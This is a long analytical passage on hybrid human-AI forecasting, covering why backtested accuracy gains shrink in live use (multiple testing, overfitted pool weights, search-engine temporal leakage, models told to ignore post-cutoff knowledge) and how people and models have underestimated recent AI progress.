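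These records have an advantage over most evidence on hybrids, because the company keeps the software's original forecast and can compare its accuracy with that of the planner's adjusted version. But the forecast can affect sales, since a company that expects to sell little will stock little, and it cannot sell more than it has. Some downward adjustments may therefore look accurate partly because they caused a shortage. Planners may also sometimes forecast too high on purpose, if they would rather have unsold goods than empty shelves.

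Fildes and colleagues found that correcting planners' biases by formula improved the adjusted forecasts. A company can do this with the pooling formula, using the planner's figure as the second forecast. If it sells 110 units on average when planners raise a software forecast from 100 to 140, it should move only a quarter of the way towards the planner's figure, a weight of 0.25. It can fit a different weight for downward changes, which have a better record than upward ones.

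Planners can also feed their judgment into the model instead of adjusting its output. Brau and colleagues found this more accurate than adjustment in a laboratory experiment and in most of their field cases, according to van Hove's (2024) opinion article *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*. McAndrew and colleagues' flu model used human forecasts in much the same way.

### Forecasting firms' trading and client work

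A trading record can, in principle, be a very good live test of whether a forecast adds anything to a market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a central bank cuts rates, the market price is 70 cents, and a model puts the chance of a cut at 55%. A trader who always bets in proportion to the disagreement might bet against 15 contracts, one for each percentage point. The trader gains $10.50 if the bank does not cut rates and loses $4.50 if it does. The average profit is $1.50 if the bank cuts rates at 60% of such meetings, and zero if it does so at 70%. Before fees, this strategy's average profit is proportional to −*M* in the earlier algebra, so it is positive only if the model deserves a positive weight in a pool with the market.

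In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, which balances its bets so that a general rise or fall in share prices has little effect. Alexander believes the founders but notes that the stock market result could be luck. His post includes no trading statements or audit.

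Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. Someone who bet everything on 16 fair coin tosses would manage it about once in 65,000 attempts. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation for a trader chosen at random, but successful traders are the ones who tell their stories, and many others may have tried and failed. The first ten doublings would have taken the account only to about $36,000, so most of the doublings came while the bets were small and less likely to move prices. The record is therefore weak evidence of what the system could earn for a client with $100 million.

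It is also unclear from the claims whether people chose or vetoed any trades, so they can't be used to judge whether a hybrid did better than the AI alone. Preseen's third place in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup is independent evidence that its bot forecasts well, but it doesn't verify the profits. Good Judgment has published more about its superforecasters, including the interest-rate and Senate comparisons, but these measure forecast accuracy, not whether clients made better decisions with the forecasts.

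Clients often want forecasts that nobody can check for years. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources for its answer of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three probably relied on much the same public information and could share the same mistake.

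## Why gains in backtests shrink in live use

Finance has the best record of what happens when a backtested system goes live, because banks sell investment strategies on the strength of backtests and then trade them with real money. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 strategies that investment banks had developed. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary) was 73% lower in live trading than in the backtest. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) studied 1,726 strategies from ten institutions and found that annual returns, rescaled to the same level of risk, fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points after launch. Liu, who works for the asset manager that supplied the data, considers this estimate a lower bound because the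 data leave out trading costs and the strategies that banks proposed but never launched.

These figures are only a rough guide to forecasting, since investment returns can also fall when other investors copy a strategy. But the gains from hybrid forecasting are small. In the main backtests, pooling a language model with a market or crowd improved the Brier score by about 0.0025 to 0.005 (on a 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better). Several common flaws in backtests change the score by at least 0.005, so any one of them could account for the whole gain.

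### Picking the best of many variants

Developers usually test many versions of a system and report the best. Suppose a team tries 40 versions on 400 resolved questions, and none is really better or worse than the baseline. On each question, the difference between a version's squared error and the baseline's has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The average difference over 400 questions has a standard error of 0.05/√400, or 0.0025. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will appear to beat the baseline by about 0.005, even though its expected gain in live use is zero.

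Versions of one system tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the lead that the best version gets by luck. If their average differences have a correlation of 0.8, that lead shrinks to about 0.0024, which is still almost as large as the gain Tiwari and colleagues measured in their backtest (0.00254). Testing only the winner for significance doesn't solve the problem, because if each of 40 independent versions has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

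ForecastBench shows the same effect. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 90 were not significantly worse than the market price before any correction for the number of tests. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, luck alone would make about two of them look significantly better. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system were the only two that did.

The problem is worse when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the vantage point of September 2024, before the presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain will score very well if that candidate wins and very badly otherwise. One that weighs both possibilities will do reasonably well either way but rarely come first. The systems at the top of a leaderboard therefore tend to be overconfident ones that guessed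 right. The winner of a human contest in 2022 admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than to be right on each question.

The simplest remedy is to choose a version of the system on one set of questions and measure its gain on another, as Metaculus does when it picks its bot team. Paleka and colleagues also recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, so that one election can affect only one of them. In finance, *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) recommends a "deflated" Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of strategies tried. Any such correction requires developers to count the versions they discarded.

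### Weights fitted to a short record

A pool's weights can also reflect luck. By the earlier formula, a weight that misses the best one raises the pool's Brier score by *A* times the square of the miss, where *A* is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. For a weight fitted on *n* resolved questions, the average squared miss is roughly *B*/(*nA*) under standard regression theory, where *B* is now the pool's Brier score. *A* cancels out, so each fitted weight adds about *B*/*n* to the Brier score on new questions. This assumes the questions are independent, and the increase is larger if many share an outcome.

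In the earlier worked example, the pool scored about 0.079 at the best weight, a gain of 0.0012 on a 0 to 1 scale. Fitting that one weight on 66 resolved questions is expected to worsen the score by as much as the pool gains. A pool that fits four weights for the same gain needs about 260 questions before its gain matches the expected loss from fitting.

This explains why a plain average is so hard to beat, which economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". Suppose the best weight on the second source is 0.4 and *A* is still 0.030. A plain average uses 0.5, which adds 0.030 × 0.1², or 0.0003, to the error. A fitted weight adds more than that until about 260 questions have resolved, even though it would be better with unlimited data.

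Researchers who score a pool on the same questions they used to fit its weights also overstate its gain, by about *B*/*n* for each weight. The total drop from backtest to live use is then about 2*B*/*n* per weight. With four weights, 200 questions and a Brier score of 0.08, the drop is 0.0032, which is more than the gain in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this error by fitting weights only to earlier questions.

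Setting the weight halfway between the fitted value and 0.5 often works better than using either one. In the example where each approach has an expected loss of 0.0003, the halfway weight halves both errors and lowers the expected loss to 0.00015. Statisticians call this shrinking the weights, and Tiwari and colleagues use a form of it when they blend each source's own weights with a common set.

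More elaborate ways of combining forecasts can fail for similar reasons. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a forecasting system several times on each question and combined the answers. In early tests, taking a plain average worked better than having a language model read the reasoning from every run and settle the disagreements, a method that Alur and colleagues had found useful in AIA Forecaster. Fitting a correction for over- or underconfidence brought no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it helped slightly with another model.

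### Information from the future

Leakage probably causes the largest errors in backtests of language models. It often happens through search. Researchers usually limit a search engine to pages from before the forecast date, but websites update old pages and search engines often misjudge dates. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated results can leak later information, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19.

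In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran date-limited Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used a language model to check 38,879 pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%. Some leaks were indirect. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

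El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. On a scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better, the model scored 0.108 when given the pages with strong leaks, 0.242 when given only clean pages, and 0.244 without any search. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from leaks. The effect on a typical question would be smaller, because they selected questions with the worst kind of leak.

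The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues describe a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A backtest in 2025 can include it only if it has already resolved, and since she would have turned 100 in 2026, the answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' backtest had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another dataset. Backtests can avoid this problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer.

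A trading backtest can leak future information if it matches news to prices by calendar date. It can pair an evening story with that afternoon's closing price and so buy before the story came out. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a news-trading rule that lost 0.067% per trade over 458 trades when the test used publication times and traded at the next market opening.

### Telling a model to forget

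A language model may have learned the outcomes of backtest questions in training, so some researchers instruct it to use only what people knew on the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and others after the latest. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to ignore everything after 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap.

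The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions and 33% on politics questions. Models built for long reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the others, although almost none of their written reasoning mentioned later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

Some of the remaining 52% may not be leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information goes out of date, so accuracy can fall after the cutoff without any leakage.

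Li and colleagues partly answer this. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period scored 0.136 on a 0 to 1 scale, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. Question difficulty can't explain the difference, but the DeepSeek model's several extra months of ordinary news may also have helped it. Telling a model to forget clearly fails, though 52% is probably too high an estimate of how much knowledge of the answers remains.

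Zhang and Stadie avoided this ambiguity by planting leaks themselves. They trained two copies of a model on text that differed only in whether news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes. One document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063 (0 to 1 scale). The gain was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth, because a model benefits little from seeing an answer it could already guess.

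A partial leak can also remove most of a forecast's squared error. If it moves the forecast halfway from the estimate the model would have made without the leak to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%.

### What leakage does to a hybrid

Leakage makes a hybrid's backtest score look better than it should and also distorts the weights. In the worked example, the first source scored 0.0800 alone, the best weight on the second was 0.2, and the gain was 0.0012. If leakage in the backtest moves each of the second source's forecasts a tenth of the way towards the outcome, the formula gives a best weight of 0.51 and an apparent gain of 0.0069, almost six times the true one. In live use, the leak is gone but the pool still uses the weight of 0.51, so it scores 0.0817, worse than the first source alone.

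Checks for leakage are not precise enough to rule out an effect as small as the gain from pooling in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at a model's cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. They found a clear sign of leakage in GPT-5.5, with an effect of 0.078 on a 0 to 1 scale at its December 2025 cutoff. Their tests of other leading models were mostly negative, but could not reliably detect leakage smaller than about 0.05, which is roughly 20 times the gain from pooling.

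Researchers can also filter the search results. Murphy limited searches by date, used a language model to remove suspicious results, restricted the data tools and blocked sites that publish the answers. A second model still found information from after the cutoff date in 1.5% of the remaining results. If the leaks are independent, a system that reads 50 results for a question has about an even chance of reading at least one leak, although many leaks will be irrelevant to the answer.

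FutureSearch's systems search a stored copy of the web, which prevents later edits from leaking in. But a live Google search determines which stored pages they get, so today's ranking can still influence the results. The company also checked whether the training data for Claude Opus 5, which ended close to the test dates, included the outcomes. The model could not answer any of five questions about events of May 2026, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the kinds of leakage their tests have not ruled out, which would make backtests easier to compare.

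### Sources that read each other

In many backtests, the language model never sees the market price, but in live use it can look up the price and traders can consult the model. Pooling the model's forecast with the market price therefore helps less. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the existing forecast halved the gain from pooling.

Market prices can also leak into a backtest. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Traders had discussed it since May 2023, so their views could be in a model's training data.

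A small movement in the price can remove most of the gain from pooling. In the worked example, the best pool is a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's. If traders who use the model push the price a tenth of the way toward the model's forecast, the market has made half of the correction, and the gain from the best pool falls by three-quarters, from 0.0012 to 0.0003. If the designer keeps the old weight of 0.2, the pool overshoots and the gain is only about 0.0001.

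There is some evidence from stock trading that a forecasting method works less well as more people use it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less well as more people used such models. Liu found little support for a similar idea. The number of competing strategies that banks launched at about the same time did not predict how far returns would fall on average.

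A hybrid can preserve some of the difference between the model's forecast and the market price by recording the forecast before the model sees any price, but it cannot stop traders from using similar models. Designers therefore need to keep re-estimating the weights from recent questions and expect the best weight for the model to fall.

### A baseline that keeps improving

A hybrid may take months to build, and its baseline may improve in that time. Market prices become more accurate within days as news arrives. On ForecastBench, the market price's Brier score fell by 0.0076 over the ten days before forecasts were due, three times the gain from pooling in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. A hybrid that uses a ten-day-old price is therefore likely to do worse than the current price alone.

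Language models improve within months, which can reduce a combined system's lead over a single model. In April 2026, FutureSearch's combination of several forecasting agents scored 0.119 on its own benchmark, and the best single model scored 0.130 (on a 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better). On the yes-or-no questions of its next benchmark, run from June to August, the combination scored 0.112 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, so the lead shrank from 0.011 to 0.004. The two benchmarks had different questions and no human forecasters, but a hybrid compared with last year's best model faces the same problem.

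The only reliable way to find out whether a hybrid is still worth its cost is to run it alongside a baseline that gets the same information at the same time. The baseline should include the newest available model working alone. This comparison can make a project look less successful than planned.

### Failures and unfamiliar questions

Backtests tend to hide failures because researchers can fix a bug and run the test again, whereas a missed deadline in live use can't be undone. Suppose a hybrid fails on 5% of questions and its software enters 50% for each of them. If its usual Brier score is 0.075 (on a 0 to 1 scale), the failures add 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.075), or about 0.009, which is more than three times the gain from pooling in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. The software can limit this loss by entering the market price or crowd average instead, because a failure then loses only the small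 gain that the hybrid would have added.

Failed runs can also make one design look better than another. Murphy tested whether a model forecasts better if it keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability. The gain looked large with Kimi K2.5, but the model submitted forecasts on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it. Failed runs counted as forecasts of 50%. The test therefore measured reliability as well as forecasting, so Murphy left these results out of the comparison. Reporting scores for all questions and for completed ones separately would make the problem visible.

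New kinds of question pose a different problem because there is no record for setting the weights. Tiwari and colleagues' method applies its common weights to a source with no history, which makes sense if the new source resembles the old ones. In IARPA's trial, the USC team's software produced poor forecasts when it matched unfamiliar questions to unsuitable data. When Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, its bots fell further behind the Pros.

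### A different mix of questions

The average gain in a backtest depends on which questions it includes. On a 0 to 1 scale, Tiwari and colleagues' pool gained 0.00229 on market and crowd questions overall, 0.00038 on Polymarket questions, and 0.00371 on Manifold questions. A user who applied the same system to a mix of 80% Polymarket and 20% Manifold questions would gain about 0.00105, less than half the overall average.

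The mix of questions can reverse which system scores better. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. The first predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses, and scores 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The second knows only the average rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.10. If 90% of the questions were about rare events, the first would score 0.025 and the second 0.058. Many live questions are about unlikely events, as ForecastBench's market prices show.

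Backtests also tend to favour topics with plentiful records. Paleka and colleagues point to a breakdown of 6,402 questions published with ForecastBench, in which half came from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions written from old news articles have another bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. Newspapers also stop covering companies that have closed, so backtests seldom include questions about those companies' later results, though a forecaster at the time could well have faced them.

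*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes early studies that reported an advantage for trading systems that use language models, based on tests of three to eight stocks over a few months. The advantage largely vanished in a later study of more than 100 stocks over 20 years, including stocks that had since disappeared from the market. The systems were too cautious when prices were rising and too aggressive when prices were falling.

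The period a backtest covers, like its questions, can be unrepresentative. Liu found that banks' backtests mostly reflected good conditions for a type of strategy before launch, rather than the skill of the particular strategy. Returns fell more than four percentage points further for strategies launched after the most favourable conditions than for those launched after the least favourable. A forecasting backtest from a quiet year could mislead in the same way.

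Researchers can reduce these problems by fixing the rule for choosing questions before seeing any results, reporting the gain for each source, and weighting those gains to match the mix of questions they expect in live use. They should also compare systems on the same questions. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, which can easily hide a small gap between two systems.

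### Where the gain held

Search results that postdate a question or reveal its answer can inflate backtest scores, though some systems have done well both in backtests and live. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes such results. With the filter, five language models scored 25 to 37 points lower on 61 old questions than with unrestricted search, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. Part of that drop may come from the filter making the test too hard, because it has access to the answer and sometimes removes genuine early evidence for it.

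Their own system, which splits a question among several agents, led the filtered backtest with 39.5 points, ahead of 36.8 for the next best. It then placed fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks of FutureX, a live weekly contest, and was first on the contest's eight-week ranking in June 2026. Across 11 runs, the filtered backtest scores had a correlation of 0.92 with live scores from one week. That correlation is less certain than it looks because the runs came from only five methods. It also doesn't show whether the better methods kept the same size lead in live use, only that they stayed better.

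FutureSearch's agents led the company's own backtest in summer 2026, and its bot came second of 284 in Metaculus's live summer tournament. The bot also won three of 11 live two-week contests between June and October and never finished below 17th. FutureSearch's best entry on ForecastBench ranked 19th of 506. These are strong results, but a high rank does not show that the backtest margin over the baseline held in live use. The forecasting software that Martinson and colleagues tested on respiratory diseases also did well live, leading the rankings after its developers had removed the advantage of revised data.

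None of these systems pooled its forecasts with a separate human forecast. No published study appears to have measured the gain of the same human-machine hybrid in a backtest and then in live use. IARPA's trial measured a gain in live use, but there was no earlier backtest of the same system to compare it with.

### A smaller gain or too few questions

When a live result falls short of the backtest, the gain may have shrunk, or the live test may only have been too small. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus points out that several papers claiming that language models beat top forecasters relied on backtests. In its own live contests, bots were still far behind the Pros in mid-2025, and there were enough questions to contradict the general claim. The contests used different questions and systems from the papers, so this gap doesn't measure how much any one system's performance fell.

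A small test can easily make the worse forecaster look better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an analysis that compares a perfect forecaster with one whose forecasts include random noise, with a difference of 6.5% between them. Over 50 questions, the noisy forecaster wins 24% of the time. The study in which 12 language models matched a crowd of 925 people used only about 30 questions.

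The result from Tiwari and colleagues' later test period was unclear, because its interval included both zero and the original gain. They estimate that confirming that gain would take about 1,800 separate events. Showing that it had halved would take around 7,000, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many events.

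## Forecasts about AI itself

Researchers have tested hybrid forecasting systems mostly on elections, interest rates, wars and epidemics. Many people now also want forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how it will affect the economy. Both people and AI systems have recently made large errors on these subjects, most of them in the same direction.

### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

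Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and included his own forecasts in the review.

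| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate of sales | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% solved by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
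| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the research group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Revenue passed the superforecasters' forecast at least five months early, and benchmark scores were much further ahead of expectations. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most of the panel, had expected AI to solve 97% of FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% more than three years before then.

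Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark equals one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

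The review's timing somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. The benchmark misses are too large to be explained by the timing. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

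### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the first correct solution to each of seven unsolved problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems (Fortune, 2026). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of them that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

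A forecast of 5% for something that happens scores about 0.90 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But other forecasts were wrong in the same direction. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

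Forecasters commonly start with how often similar things have happened. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, which is close to the 5% forecast. They were working without AI, so that rate was a poor guide to 2026.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the mathematics does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP. The panel's question counts a Millennium Prize Problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which takes at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The Clay Institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the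 only problem solved earlier, came seven years after publication. A similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve "no".

Alexander treats the 5% as a forecast about the mathematics. If the forecasters' question used the Clay Institute's rules, 5% was too high. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has another set of conditions, requiring an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A system that pools forecasts from several sites could easily average answers to questions that look alike but have different conditions.

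### When AI would match the superforecasters

In February 2026 the institute published LEAP forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many of those who expected an early date had also argued that it would mean little. They cited the age of the human scores and the many data-based questions, and said that some system would win by luck after enough rounds. Another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment added that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions.

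Five months later the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The 2028 forecast was for beating them, so it could still turn out to be right, but the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033 look much too late. A linear extrapolation of past scores came closer than the median of any group. It appeared in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and had put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

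Here the superforecasters were the least slow of the three groups, the reverse of Todd's general finding. On Good Judgment's reading, they may have chosen an early date because they thought the test was easy to beat. If so, the result doesn't show that they better understood how fast AI was improving.

### What scores exist for AI questions

No one appears to have published a score for bots, Pros or a pool of the two on AI questions alone. AI was one of 17 subjects in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, but Metaculus broke the scores down only by type of question, such as yes-or-no or numeric. People and bots both answered 99 questions. If these were spread evenly over the subjects, about six would have been on AI, too few to compare the two groups.

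The closest thing to a pooled score is for human forecasters. An older review by Metaculus found that its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI (0 to 1 scale, lower is better), slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Prieto (2023) notes in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that this score was worse than the site's average across all subjects.

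The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, but the questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result does not measure their accuracy on AI alone.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a backtest that gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 AI advances. People judged correctly whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, and GPT-4o 52.5%. People were also better at picking the method that would succeed, by 67% to 40%, and at predicting the date. The people made their forecasts after the events, and although they had to skip any they recognised, some may have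 half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. The study did not pool the two sets of answers, so it can't show whether a hybrid would have beaten people alone.

### Mistakes that people and models share

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose people give each of many AI milestones a 20% chance, a model gives each 30%, and half of them happen. Any ordinary weighted average falls between 20% and 30%. Even at 30%, the pooled forecast is 20 points too low, which adds 0.04 to its Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale. That is about 16 times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues measured from pooling.

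Here the formula for the best weight gives the model a weight of 3 and the people a weight of −2, which moves the pooled forecast to 50%. A designer would need a long record of AI milestones to find those weights, and they would perform very badly on subjects where people and models err in different directions.

In the Millennium Prize case, pooling could not have helped, since Alexander reports the same 5% for the human and AI forecasters. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse, because the fixed formula that turns 70% into 81% turns 5% into about 0.6%.

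The LEAP results suggest that skilled human groups also hold similar views about AI. The median expert put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 at 20.4%, and the median superforecaster put it at 20.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved, which leaves less disagreement for a pooled forecast to draw on.

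Models may tend to forecast slow change partly because their developers tell them to. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots tell them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions about wars and elections, but not for questions about a benchmark on which the best score rises every few months.

Some direct evidence suggests that models expect AI advances too late, though it is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues asked six models when thousands of scientific advances would appear, and the median forecast was too late for every model, by four to 26 months. But the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, at most seven months after GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. Its forecasts could therefore be years too late but only a few months too early. One question avoided this problem.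 In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so the next month, earlier than any of them had forecast.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, report a similar bias. Five leading models predicted how much each of 269 ideas would change the accuracy of a machine-learning program. When an idea changed the result by two units, the best model had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average and the worst 0.5, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five underestimate large changes.

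That conclusion depends on starting from the outcomes. Some ideas have large effects for reasons nobody could have known, so even a sensible forecaster will seem to have underestimated them. Starting from the forecasts gives the opposite result. The study's figures imply that when a model predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged only 0.6 to 0.8 units, depending on the model, so the models' large predictions were too large on average. Judging forecasters of AI by its most surprising successes is the same mistake.

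### Weights and models from other subjects

A hybrid system that has never forecast AI has to combine human and machine forecasts using weights from politics, economics or sport. Those weights may not work well for AI, because *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting skill varies with the kind of question. People's skill may not transfer either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI's technical progress did worse on politics and culture. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known scenario from 2021, most of the technical predictions came true but most of the political ones did not.

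Nardo attributes the technical successes largely to extending steady trends even when the result sounded like science fiction. This suggests giving a simple trend model more weight on AI benchmarks than on elections, and the ForecastBench projection supports that. But Todd's early forecasts also assumed that a trend would continue, and they underestimated the pace of progress because it sped up.

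Forecasting a trend also requires a stable measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of METR's test of how long a task AI can complete. A doubling of task length on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Someone who correctly forecast growth on the old version would therefore appear to have underestimated it if scored on the new one. The comparison is rough because it uses only the seven systems that had been tested on both versions.

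Learning new weights from AI questions would take years. Metaculus's review covers 64 questions, a long record for this subject, but at their Brier score, the expected loss from fitting even one weight on them is about 0.003, more than the 0.0025 that pooling gained in Tiwari and colleagues' backtest. Many of the questions people care about most will not resolve for decades. One LEAP question is whether more than half of LEAP's panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert expects that by 2050.

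Good questions also take a lot of work to write. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that the effort of providing them makes AI "a bit of a bad fit". One remedy it describes is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combine the answers into an index. This covers the idea better, but the answers are so closely related that they add little to the record used to set weights.

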